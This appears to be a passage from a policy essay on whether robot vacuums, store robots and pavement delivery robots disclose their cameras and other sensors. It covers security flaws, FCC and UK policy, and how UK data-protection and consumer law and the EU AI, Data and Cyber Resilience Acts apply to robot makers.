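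In July 2026 a researcher found a flaw in Shark vacuum cleaners that exposed live camera feeds, stored maps of homes and wifi passwords. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that the researcher counted more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one server region within 24 hours, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a test command. That figure measures exposure, not how many homes anyone watched. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, issued a patch on 20 July and said it had "completely addressed" the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

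Eight days later, the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of products that it considers a national security risk. According to Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers*, the restrictions cover mobile robots over 4.4 pounds (about 2 kg), including the dock, that can navigate, avoid obstacles and take commands from a distance. Companies need an exemption to sell new foreign-made models, but shops may still sell models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners may keep their robots.

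The American government mentioned these robots' "high-fidelity sensors" among its reasons for the ban. But the ban does very little for sensor transparency, because it depends on where a robot and its parts come from, whereas the German regulator looked at how a toy was designed. A vacuum cleaner that qualifies as American-made could have a hidden camera and still fall outside the ban.

Justin Stewart, who works on digital privacy at Consumer Reports, noted that companies seeking an exemption must describe their ownership, components and plans for American manufacturing, but face "not one question about encryption". They also don't have to explain what happens to data when an owner sells the robot. The ban may make existing robots less safe, because the FCC guarantees permission for security updates only until 1 January 2029, though it could extend that date, as it has for routers.

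Manufacturers responded cautiously. iRobot said it was working with the FCC to understand the rule, and Eufy said its current products would keep receiving updates. Matic, which already assembles its robots in the United States, said it planned to manufacture them there too. An industry association asked for policies that focus on "genuine security risks".

### Wired lights, software warnings, shutters and notices

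A hardware measure depends on how the machine is built, so an intruder cannot switch it off by changing the software, whereas a software measure works only while the program does what its maker intended. Hardware measures include a light that shares the camera's power supply, a shutter that the owner closes by hand, and a printed notice. The Ecovacs sound file was a software measure. The table applies each measure to the doll and the first two vacuum cleaners.

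| Measure | Cayla: a stranger listens | Ecovacs: an intruder watches | iRobot: contractors share images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light wired to the sensor's power | Reveals listening when the doll should be off | Reveals filming when the robot should be idle | No help |
| Light or sound run by software | Helps unless the intruder disables it | Helps unless the intruder disables it | No help |
| Lens shutter or microphone switch | Prevents listening while the microphone is off | Blocks the view while closed, but not the sound | Would have prevented the test itself |
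| Written notice | Reveals the microphone but not the listener | Reveals the camera but not the intruder | Present, but did not prevent the sharing |

With a wired light, the camera cannot run unless the light is on. This is the only one of the four measures that could have revealed a quiet intruder who had full control of an Ecovacs robot. But if the software can power the camera separately, an intruder could film with the light off, as in the attack on older Mac laptops.

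Even a wired light that works perfectly shows only that the sensor has power. A vacuum cleaner may need its camera to avoid shoes and socks, so the light would be on throughout every cleaning run, whether or not a stranger was also watching. People would soon stop paying attention to it. The light becomes much more informative if the maker cuts the camera's power whenever the robot is in its dock, because a light on a docked robot then means that something is wrong, although somebody still has to notice it.

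A software warning can give people more detail than a wired light. It could speak only when the camera is sending live video to a phone, and stay silent when the camera is just helping the robot to steer. It also gives some protection against a person who has the owner's password, such as a former partner, but cannot alter the robot's files. Ecovacs's advice to change passwords suggests that the intruders may have got in by using them. A manufacturer could fit both a wired light to show that the camera is on and a voice to announce that somebody is watching.

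A shutter that the owner closes by hand blocks the camera even if an intruder has complete control of the software, but if a motor moves the shutter, the intruder may be able to open it. A vacuum cleaner that steers by camera cannot clean with the shutter closed, so the owner must open it before each run and remember to close it afterwards. A flap on the dock could cover the lens automatically. An intruder who can drive the robot could drive it out of the dock, but the household might hear it move.

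Covering the lens does not stop a device from recording sound. A switch that cuts power to the microphone does, and it would have removed much of the danger from Cayla between play sessions if parents had used it. Leaving out the microphone is more reliable still. That would have been impossible for a talking doll, but a vacuum cleaner does not need a microphone to clean a floor.

An intruder cannot delete a printed notice remotely, and the notice still works when the battery is flat. However, its text is fixed, so it cannot show when the camera is on. It may also be incomplete. A 2021 review, Mozilla Foundation's *Ecovacs Deebot*, raised the possibility that a vacuum cleaner's laser sensor, which normally measures distances, could pick up speech without a microphone. A light wired to the microphone would stay off, and few people who read "laser distance sensor" on a label would realise that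 the sensor could pick up what they say. Makers cannot foresee every use of a sensor, but they can correct the notice once they learn of one.

### After the recording leaves the robot

Lights and notices do not affect what a company does with recordings it already holds. Ecovacs collected photos, videos and voice recordings from customers' homes to train its AI models, according to Julian Fell's ABC News report *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*. The company replied that its users were "willingly participating" in a product improvement programme, but their guests had not agreed to take part, even if every owner had.

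Cayla prompted a similar complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. *Germany Bans Talking Doll* quotes the allegation that the voice recordings were "stored and used for purposes beyond providing for the toy's functionality". A light on the doll could have shown a child that it was listening, but not how the company would later use the recordings.

Stored recordings can also leak. In December 2025, Ecovacs disclosed in its *Security Announcement* (2025) that a weakness on its servers could have exposed maps of homes and camera footage. It rated the flaw high in severity and fixed it on the servers, so owners did not need to do anything. Closing the camera's shutter would not have protected footage that was already stored.

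A maker can reduce this risk by processing and deleting images on the robot. iRobot says its retail J series does this with pictures of people. This protects against later sharing better than any indicator, but people in the home cannot confirm it by looking at the robot. An independent tester would have to check what the robot sends out.

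## Robots in shops and on pavements

Schafer and Edwards propose an exchange of duties in which makers would disclose what their robots sense and people nearby would stop interfering with the machines. In shops and on pavements, this exchange depends on bystanders who did not choose the robot and may not know who runs it. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, chose to buy it and can unplug it.

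### Marty's googly eyes

In 2019 the supermarket chain Giant Food Stores announced that it would put robots called Marty in 172 shops on the East Coast of the United States. *Why putting googly eyes on robots makes them inherently less threatening* (Tarantola, 2019) reports that Marty navigates by laser but has oversized googly eyes. The chain's president said the eyes made the robot "a bit more fun".

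Marty easily meets Principle 4's requirement that a robot's machine nature be transparent, since nobody would mistake it for a living thing. But its eyes could mislead someone who took them literally into thinking that Marty looks straight ahead and sees roughly what a person sees, whereas its laser system measures distances and works in the dark.

Few shoppers probably take them literally, but eyes can affect even people who know they are fake. Amrisha Vaish, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, told Tarantola that her team put different pictures above a children's museum's donation jar over 28 weeks. Donations averaged $27 in the weeks when the picture showed human eyes, about $12 more than when it showed a chair, a nose or a mouth. Marty's eyes may likewise make shoppers feel watched, whatever the robot records. The feeling can wear off, though. When Vaish put a picture of eyes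 near a shared supply of milk, people took much less at first but then returned to their old habits.

Whether the eyes mislead anyone depends partly on whether Marty has cameras as well as the laser. If it has only the laser, the eyes make it seem more capable than it is, and the worst result is that shoppers behave a little more carefully than they need to. If it also has cameras, the eyes are a fair hint that shoppers are being watched, but shoppers can't tell from them where the cameras point or who receives the pictures. A contributor to the technology site Stacey on IoT, who follows connected devices closely and often met Marty at a local Giant, guessed that for all a customer knows, the robot might be taking pictures for a facial recognition database.

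Marty would therefore fail a duty to inform people about its sensors unless the shop explains them somewhere. It might meet the narrower duty not to mislead, because its googly eyes are obviously a joke, but someone would have to ask shoppers what they think Marty can see to confirm this.

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, recommends notices at the entrances to areas where robots operate, describing what data the robots can collect and whom to contact. A shop can do this at little cost, but a pavement has no entrance where a notice could go.

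### What delivery robots record

Pavement delivery robots are low, wheeled boxes that carry takeaways and groceries. Warnes (2026) reports in *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* that Starship Technologies, the market leader, has focused its expansion on the UK. The company told openDemocracy that its robots had made more than 11 million trips worldwide.

Starship Technologies states on its help page that each of its robots has twelve cameras. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a live feed and a recording. A remote operator (a person elsewhere who sees through the robot's sensors or controls it) occasionally opens the live feed when the robot encounters something unexpected. The recording is stored on the robot's hard drive, and the company may upload parts of it for mapping, software testing and incident analysis.

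The company says it has no wish to identify anyone. It lowers the resolution of the live feed and obscures people's identities. Some of its fixed cameras show only what is at knee level or below, and the robots record no sound. These measures protect even people who never notice the robot. But a camera aimed at an adult's knees may be level with a toddler's face, or with somebody sleeping in a doorway.

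The two pages give rather different impressions of how long footage lasts. The help page says high-resolution images generally stay on the robot for "a very short duration". Under the policy, the company may keep recordings on the robot for up to 30 days, most uploaded images for 90, and a small minority for longer.

Passers-by have to find all this out for themselves. The policy is written mainly for customers, who can ask for deletion by pressing a button in the app. Anyone else can email the company with their full name, but the company may have to verify their identity before it responds. It would then have to find them in deliberately blurred footage, so the right to deletion becomes less useful as the blurring becomes more effective.

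A pedestrian cannot easily tell whether a person is watching through a delivery robot's camera. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* reports that remote operators still often drive delivery robots, although Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats in Los Angeles, has advertised its machines as "AI-powered". An indicator could show when somebody opens the live feed. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026) are studying a Starship fleet in Stockholm with the company as a partner. Their *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* notes that the robots already use lights and sounds to interact with people, but that no clear standards guide the design of such signals. A blue light could therefore mean different things on different companies' robots.

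Other sensors may collect more than people expect. In October 2026 two customers in Chicago filed class actions against Serve and another operator, Coco Robotics. They allege that the robots' cameras and laser sensors (lidar) recorded measurements of their faces and hands as they collected their orders. Both companies dispute this, as Heather (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers' Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*. The customers also allege that the data was used to train AI systems, according to Tech Times UK's *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. If they are true, a notice that named the lidar without explaining what it recorded or how the data was used would have left out almost everything customers needed to know.

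### Footage for the police

In early 2023 two men tried to steal a Serve robot in Hollywood. The robot got away, the police arrested the men, and a court convicted them. Emails that 404 Media obtained show that Serve sent the police a video in March without waiting for a legal order, and uploaded footage again in July in connection with a subpoena. A detective on the case said there was no way to identify the men without the video.

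After the story came out, the Los Angeles police said that they received footage only when the robot company was itself the victim of a crime, according to Quintana (2023), in *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"*. Serve's privacy policy, however, allowed the company to share information whenever it thought this necessary to protect itself, the people who dealt with it or the public. At the time, the policy mentioned video only in connection with what users posted on Serve's app and forums, so a pedestrian who read it would not have learned that the robots filmed the street. Starship's policy discloses that the company may share limited data with the police to prevent or detect crime.

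Few people would object to a company giving the police footage of its own robot being stolen. The surveillance researcher Chris Gilliard was more worried about what a company would do if the police asked for footage of a whole neighbourhood. 404 Media found no such request, and the police said they knew of no similar incident.

Even the theft case doesn't fit Schafer and Edwards's terms, which let the operator use a robot's recordings only for safe operation and then require their destruction. Workable terms would need an exception for crimes against the robot and a rule about everyone else in the recordings.

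### The British dispute

In Britain the argument has mostly been about space and safety. The Highways Act 1835 bans "carriages" from pavements, and it is unclear whether a delivery robot is one. The transport minister Hendy (2025) wrote to a fellow peer that the robots were probably legally "mechanically propelled vehicles", and also motor vehicles if intended for use on the road. He added that no court had tested whether companies may run them.

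Companies run delivery robots anyway. In October 2026 the pedestrian charity Living Streets counted seven English towns and cities with them, including Leeds, Bristol and Cambridge. That month Deliveroo announced it would start using Coco's robots in Canary Wharf, Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham, according to *Deliveroo to roll out delivery robots in five UK locations* (Young, 2026).

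The government told Parliament in May that it had approved none of these operations (Department for Transport, *Delivery Services*, 2026). In July a minister said that the existing robots operated in partnership with the local authority. Living Streets' *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), a letter sent to the transport secretary a few days earlier, describes an exception in Sheffield. Starship set up a hub at a scout hut there without notifying residents, ward councillors or the council's transport and planning officers. The council's electoral manager found the hub while checking access to the building, which was a polling station, and the council opened a planning investigation.

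Ministers now want official trials under a planned Regulating for Growth Bill. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), official guidance for businesses, says the new powers would let the government suspend or modify a law for approved companies, and make the change permanent if testing showed that the product was safe and effective. Local leaders would decide whether to host a robot trial. In July the Department for Transport promised that no permanent regulations would come into force without detailed public consultation. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) says the powers will be ready in 2027 and could be used for delivery robots. It also tells ministers that public consultations "are not always required". This does not withdraw the July promise, but campaigners have reason to ask whether it still holds.

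Living Streets wants delivery robots banned from pavements. In its letter, it describes them as a hazard that a white cane or guide dog cannot reliably detect, and points out that a wheelchair user may be unable to get round one if there is no dropped kerb nearby. A disability campaigner quoted in Road Safety GB's *Living Streets raises concerns over delivery robots operating on UK pavements* calls them a barrier that can "move into your path". Blind people's interests are mixed, however. TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon* reports that a popular navigation app for blind people called the robots a "major step forward" for safety.

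The industry also wants clearer law, but its aim is to expand. Rory Daniels of the trade body techUK argued in Moloney (2026), *The Debate*, that the robots bring shopping and medicine to people who cannot leave home, and that a national framework should put safety and accessibility first. He cited a county council survey in which 93 per cent of Cambridgeshire residents liked or loved their local robots. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the charity Living Streets cites a YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of people in the UK said the robots should not be on pavements. The charity's own campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, puts opposition at half. People may warm to robots they see every day, or those who already liked the robots may have been more likely to answer the Cambridgeshire survey. Without details of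 who answered, these figures give little support to either side.

Cameras hardly feature in this dispute. Warnes lists privacy among the public's concerns, but the Living Streets letter does not mention it, and the July promise to study the effect on pedestrians does not specify what the robots record. Deliveroo's chief executive, Miki Kuusi, said that people's fears fade once they see how the robots "blend in". This is bad for sensor transparency, because people are unlikely to think about a robot's cameras once they stop noticing the robot.

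### Whether bystanders would cooperate

Schafer and Edwards guessed that people would interfere less with robots if they were assured of fair treatment. The incidents in Los Angeles and Britain can't confirm this, because nobody compared robots that disclosed their sensors with robots that did not.

The press reports give some idea of why people interfere with the robots. Besides the attempted theft, Serve told the police that a driver had repeatedly rammed one of its robots and wedged it into a parking structure. Coco wrote that people occasionally blocked its robots or tried to break into them. None of these accounts mentions anyone covering a camera or objecting to being filmed. 404 Media connects the hostility with robots getting in people's way, and a thief may simply want the machine or the food inside. A handful of press reports is weak evidence, but these don't support the fear that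 visible sensors invite attack. Hiding the cameras would probably not have prevented any of these incidents.

Conspicuous cameras might protect a robot. Vaish told Tarantola that images of eyes can reduce littering and bicycle theft, and the Hollywood thieves might have hesitated if they had known how well the robot could film them. Deterrence would be a commercial reason for disclosure, but the exchange relies on goodwill, and a person who resents being filmed could become more hostile on learning that a robot has twelve cameras.

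The planned British trials could settle some of this at little cost. An operator could put a large, clear notice about cameras and remote operators on half its robots, send all of them along the same routes, and count how often people tampered with each group.

Much of what stops a robot is ordinary street activity rather than tampering. In Stockholm, Pelikan and colleagues saw Christmas tree sales affect the robots' routes, and their partners worried about who would be liable if a badly placed shop sign caused a collision. People also obstruct robots by using the pavement. In autumn 2026 Living Streets published a video of a Starship robot colliding with Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Starship accused the charity of selective editing and said that Green had moved into the robot's path. She replied that dropped kerbs are there for wheelchair users and that she doesn't have "the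 luxury of not using them".

Whatever happened in that collision, a duty to cooperate with robots would be much harder on Green than on someone who can step off the kerb. She would also get nothing in return, since a label listing the robot's cameras would not help her get past. Bystanders should therefore owe at most a duty not to deliberately damage or trap the robot, and should never be required to give way to it.

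People who object to robots also have lawful ways to resist them. Popular Science reports that more than 3,600 people in Chicago signed a petition for a citywide ban, and that an alderman temporarily barred Serve and Coco from his ward. Better labels would give such campaigners more to object to, so a maker that disclosed its sensors to reduce opposition might not succeed.

### Consent on a public street

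Consent normally requires that a person knows what they are agreeing to and can refuse. A pedestrian usually learns about a delivery robot when it is already close enough to film them, and a blind person may not know that it is there. Crossing the road is a poor way to refuse being filmed, and for many disabled people the pavement is the only safe route.

Starship's policy treats the use of its services as consent. For incidental recordings of identifiable people, such as passers-by, it relies instead on "legitimate interests", a ground in data protection law that does not require their agreement. This is more honest than claiming that everyone on the pavement has consented. The contributor to Stacey on IoT assumes that some camera or microphone may be recording in public places. Many people probably assume the same, but that does not mean they agree to be recorded.

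On a street, the closest thing to consent is a decision by the local council, which answers to residents. A council could allow a trial only if the robots have low-resolution cameras and the operator deletes recordings quickly and publishes a rule on police requests. It could also require each robot to carry a notice in large type and provide a spoken version for people who can't read it. The council would be deciding on behalf of residents who disagree, as it does about CCTV, but they could at least vote against the council. This works only if the council knows about the trial before the operator opens a hub.

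## What UK and EU law already requires of robot makers

A council that attached privacy conditions to a delivery robot trial would be adding to duties that operators already have. Some of what Schafer and Edwards proposed in 2017 is law in Britain, and more of it is law in the European Union. But the strictest rules bind organisations that use people's data, whereas Schafer and Edwards wanted to bind designers. If a company designs and sells a robot but never receives anything the robot records, most of the duties fall on someone else, and sometimes on no one.

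### Makers that never handle the data

Britain's main privacy law is the UK GDPR, its version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use information about identifiable people. A controller must use the information fairly, collect only what its purpose requires and tell people what it is doing.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law, explained the last of these duties in *How should we tell people what we're doing?*, a chapter of its 2025 draft guidance on connected products. When controllers collect people's information, they must tell those people why they are using it, what types they use, how long they keep it, what decisions they make with it and whether they share it. The ICO adds that using people's information without telling them is unlikely to be fair.

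These rules would have applied if iRobot had tested its Roombas in British homes, because iRobot collected the images for its own purposes. It would have had to tell testers that it shared their images with other companies. The ICO's list does not cover whether a person will look at the images, which was one of the testers' complaints, but the general duty of fairness might well require a company to disclose this.

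It is less clear whether a maker that receives no data from its robots is a controller. In another chapter, *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?*, the ICO explains that the controller is whoever makes the overarching decisions about how and why to use the data, whatever a contract may say. A manufacturer may become a controller by collecting data for its own purposes, and its part in deciding what the product does may also count. The ICO could therefore argue that a company which designs a robot to film its surroundings has decided how and why it films. That argument is much weaker if the owner switches the robot on, keeps the footage and uses it as they like.

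According to the same chapter, makers of electronic toys that never connect to the internet "must still follow a data protection by design approach", even if they collect no information from the toys. This approach means planning for privacy from the design stage onwards. The ICO's *About this guidance* explains that "must" refers to a legal requirement. But the duty comes from Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which binds controllers, and the law's preamble only encourages other makers to take data protection into account. The ICO also wrote its advice for product designers on the assumption that their organisation is a controller. It has since amended the section on children, where the sentence about toys appeared. The maker of an offline toy would be wise to follow the advice, but a court might well decide that the maker had no legal duty to do so.

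A robot's owner often has no duty either, because the UK GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. *Connected products* (James and Gascoigne, 2026) points out that manufacturers cannot use this exemption for data they process themselves. But suppose a robot films a dinner party and saves the video on a memory card that only its owner can read. The maker has no data and the owner is probably exempt, so data protection law may not require anyone to tell the guests.

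Data protection law also regulates what organisations do with data, whereas the 2017 amendment concerns what a robot can sense. A maker might fit a microphone that it plans to switch on with a later software update. Until then the microphone collects no speech, so the maker has no use of speech to disclose under the UK GDPR. Schafer and Edwards would want people to know about the microphone from the first day. They would also want people to know which way a camera points, but a controller can usually satisfy the law by explaining that it collects video.

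### Lights are optional in Britain

The ICO published its final guidance on 11 June 2026, along with a summary for manufacturers, *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026). Makers should collect only the data that is strictly necessary, set products to protect privacy by default, and explain in plain language how they use data "at relevant points across the whole product". Before they start, most will have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to people. James and Gascoigne note that the guidance explains existing law and adds no new requirements.

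The guidance covers connected toys and domestic appliances, which would include Cayla and a robot vacuum cleaner, but not autonomous vehicles or products in business settings. Marty therefore falls outside it, and a delivery robot almost certainly does too, although the UK GDPR still applies to the companies that run them. In separate guidance on video surveillance, the ICO tells organisations that operate cameras to use clear signs. A company that monitors public places on a large scale must always do an impact assessment, but it doesn't have to publish it, so pedestrians may learn nothing from it.

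The ICO's draft guidance said makers "could" use lights and sounds on the product to show that it is on and processing personal information, such as a light on a security camera that comes on during recording. The ICO uses "could" for an option and "should" for what it expects of a company unless there is a good reason to do otherwise. The ICO's account of what it changed after consultation, in *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services*, does not mention strengthening this point.

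Leaving the choice to makers has some merit. Portnoff and colleagues found that people easily miss a small light, so makers could comply with a rule requiring one without informing anybody. A better rule would specify the result, for example that people in the same room can tell when a robot is recording, and let makers prove by testing that their design achieves it.

The guidance is weakest on people who did not set up the product. The draft required companies to give privacy information to "all potential users" whose data they process, but acknowledged that this may be difficult when some have no account. It suggested using the product's screen or speaker, its app store page, or the shop listing. A visiting plumber might hear a spoken notice but is unlikely to check an app store for information about a customer's vacuum cleaner.

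Several of the 13 respondents to the consultation asked for more on shared products, and the ICO added illustrations of the controls that makers should offer. It still admits in the final text that obtaining consent from people without accounts "may be difficult". The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026), calls this the guidance's most candid moment and asks what happens if somebody won't open an account. Two respondents also raised domestic violence. The ICO acknowledged that abusers may use connected products to control people but chose not to discuss it in detail. That is a pity, because a person whose partner controls the robot's app needs a signal on the robot more than almost anybody else.

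Under the separate Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, a company that stores information on a connected product, or retrieves information from it, must explain why to the user and get the user's consent. The regulations exempt what is strictly necessary, which can include some diagnostic data. They would restrict a maker that wanted to copy images from a customer's robot for its own research, but would not require the maker to get consent from the customer's guests.

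### Security and consumer law in Britain

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 binds manufacturers directly, whether or not they handle personal data. Its security rules have applied since April 2024 to connectable products sold to British consumers, including products from abroad. According to James and Gascoigne's summary, makers may not use generic default passwords. They must publish a way to report security problems, with timescales for a response, and the minimum period for which they will supply updates. Importers and retailers must check that makers have complied, and penalties can reach £10 million.

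The required timetable for responding to security reports might have helped the researchers who reported flaws in Ecovacs's robots. But none of the three rules requires a maker to fix a flaw, tell people about a microphone or fit a warning that an intruder cannot delete. A robot with a concealed camera could therefore comply with all three.

Consumer law deals more directly with deception. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited traders from misleading consumers, including by leaving out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. A trader offering a product for sale must also state its main characteristics. A buyer would probably want to know that a vacuum cleaner has a microphone, so hiding this could well break the law. A maker that sells through a shop may still be responsible for its own advertising and packaging.

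Müller had this kind of law in mind when he wrote that part of Principle 4 was already a legal duty. The rules continue to apply after the sale, so they could also cover a manufacturer that charges for a toy's supposed needs. Like Principle 4, they take account of especially vulnerable consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces them and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

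However, consumer law protects people in their dealings with traders, so a guest who bought nothing from the maker cannot complain that the packaging misled her. The law is also concerned with whether information affects a decision to buy, so a buyer who learned about the robot's camera from the box has little ground for complaint if nothing on the robot shows when it is filming.

### The dispute over a British AI law

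British law has no general rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that this whole area needs new legislation. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee found that AI systems are opaque because it is unclear why they produce their results and because people often do not know that a system is affecting them.

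The committee also complained that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. Its argument is about AI in general but fits robots well, because a care home can put up a notice about its robot's camera, but only the manufacturer can wire a light to the camera's power supply or leave out a sensor.

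The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses. The government's two-month deadline to respond passed in mid-November, and it appears not to have published a reply by early December.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, concluded in July that English law can largely deal with harm from AI through contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules, without a special liability regime (summarised in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026).

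The taskforce may be right about compensation, because someone injured by a robot will usually know and can sue. But a person who does not know that a robot recorded her has no reason to consult a lawyer, so being able to sue afterwards is a poor substitute for being told beforehand. The taskforce considered who pays for harm, which leaves the committee's complaint about people's ignorance largely unanswered.

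### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU has a much more direct rule about telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A robot maker can therefore have this duty even if it is based outside the EU or never receives any data.

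This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, had just amended the Act to delay the rules on high-risk systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm alert, confirms that the transparency duties went ahead. The omnibus gave existing systems that generate text, images or sound until 2 December to mark their output in a machine-readable way, but it gave interactive systems no extra time. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

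The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the clearest account of how Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to robots. They do not bind the courts, but national authorities are likely to follow them. The systems they cover include humanoid robots, "cobots" that work alongside people, and robotic companion pets. Every person should receive the information Article 50 requires by their first interaction with the system, so a visitor who strokes a robot dog has the same right to it as the owner. A statement in a manual or in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, which makes Article 50 the closest European law comes to requiring transparency by design.

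The maker doesn't have to tell people what is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt". A robot's nature is more obvious if it has visible mechanical parts and less obvious if it closely resembles a real animal. The maker also has to consider who is likely to meet the robot, and cannot rely on the exception if they include children, old people or people with cognitive disabilities for whom its nature is less obvious.

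The Commission gives AI inside ordinary home appliances as an example of an obvious case, and a robot vacuum cleaner would normally qualify. It gives a lifelike robotic pet as an example of a case that is not obvious. If Paro's software counts as AI under the Act, its maker would therefore have trouble relying on the exception for obvious cases. A toy that only plays fixed responses might fall outside the Act altogether, even if it looks lifelike.

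The Commission thinks a single prominent notice will usually be enough, but that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for vulnerable people and for users who may become attached to a companion. This resembles Scheutz's proposal for continuous reminders, and Sharkey and Sharkey's worry about losing the therapeutic benefit applies to both. But the Commission also asks for disclosures to be proportionate to their context, so a care home might argue for gentle, occasional explanations.

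A maker must also design its system to disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused. This is easier for a talking humanoid than for Paro, a robot seal that can only squeak. The Commission does not consider a distinctive tone enough by itself, so Paro's maker might need to add a label on the robot or a spoken message.

In one respect, Article 50 requires less than Principle 4. People must learn that the robot is artificial, but not that it has no feelings or needs, so a toy could introduce itself as an AI companion and then complain of loneliness. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age or disability in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. This ban is close to the first half of Principle 4. But paying a few pounds to cheer up a toy would probably not count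 as significant harm.

The gap is bigger for sensors. The Commission does not regard a system that only collects data passively as interacting with people, so Article 50's main duty does not require a maker to notify someone its robot films from across the street. It also does not require the maker to disclose that a remote operator is watching. People might learn that they are talking to an AI system and wrongly conclude that no human can see them.

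Another paragraph of Article 50 does cover some kinds of sensing. Anyone who deploys an AI system that uses biometric data to infer people's emotions or sort them into categories must inform the people exposed to it. A shop would have to tell customers if its robot inferred their emotions from their expressions. But the duty falls on the deployer, and private individuals are exempt when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so the owner of a home robot does not have to tell a dinner guest that it infers their mood. The guest would have to rely on the maker's data protection duties, which apply only if the maker receives the data.

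### Sensors, security and machines in EU law

Three EU laws on products cover some of what the AI Act omits. The Data Act is mainly meant to give people control of the data from their connected products. Since September 2025, Article 3 has also required anyone who sells, rents or leases a connected product to tell the customer beforehand what type of data it can generate and roughly how much. They must also say whether the product generates data continuously and in real time, whether it stores data on the device or on a remote server, and how the customer can retrieve or erase the data. A company that provides a connected service, such as the robot's app, must explain whether it or others expect to use the data and for what purposes.

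This is the closest existing law to Schafer and Edwards's broader duty to disclose sensors. Someone buying a robot would learn that it produces images, distance measurements or sound, but not necessarily that it can see behind itself or detect heat through bedclothes, because the required information covers the type of data rather than the sensors' field of view. The information goes to the customer before the purchase, so a guest who arrives later has no right to it.

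Article 3 also requires makers to design connected products so that users can, by default, easily access the data the products generate. This applies to products placed on the market after 12 September 2026. Owners could learn a good deal about a robot from this data, for example by looking at the pictures its camera takes. But the same access could help intruders reach the data, a risk that Theodorou and colleagues identified. Small companies are largely exempt from these rules, which matters in robotics because many makers are start-ups.

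A second EU "digital omnibus", which would amend the Data Act and the GDPR, was still going through the legislative process on 1 July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). It is separate from the AI omnibus, which became law that month. Britain has no equivalent of Article 3, though James and Gascoigne expect secondary legislation on data sharing under the Data (Use and Access) Act.

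The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital parts, from planning and design to the handling of flaws after sale. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities since September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act goes well beyond the three British rules because it requires makers to deal with flaws as well as publish a way to report them.

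Two of its requirements concern privacy. A product may process only the data it needs for its intended purpose. This binds the manufacturer even when somebody else is the data controller, so a company selling a vacuum cleaner with a microphone would have to explain what the microphone is for. Products must also keep records of relevant internal activity, such as access to data. These records could help an investigator discover that a stranger had watched a family through its robot, but the family would need some other signal to notice at the time.

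The last of the three laws, the Machinery Regulation, sets ergonomics requirements for machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour is meant to evolve. Where relevant, makers must design these machines to respond to people appropriately, in words, gestures or facial expressions, and to communicate what they are going to do and why. The Bath researchers' display did something similar when it showed which goal R5 was pursuing.

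The rule has two limits. The explanation is for "operators", meaning people who run, clean, repair or otherwise work on the machine, so the rule would cover a factory worker using a cobot but not a customer walking past Marty. The regulation also excludes most household electrical appliances, since other laws cover their safety. A robot vacuum cleaner would normally be exempt, but a humanoid that does several household jobs might be harder to classify.

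The EU Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers worried about overlaps if both the regulation and the AI Act applied to the same machine, so the AI omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves most regulation to sector-specific law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI in machinery yet, but that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full. Makers will therefore have to work out for themselves how a robot should explain what it is about to do.

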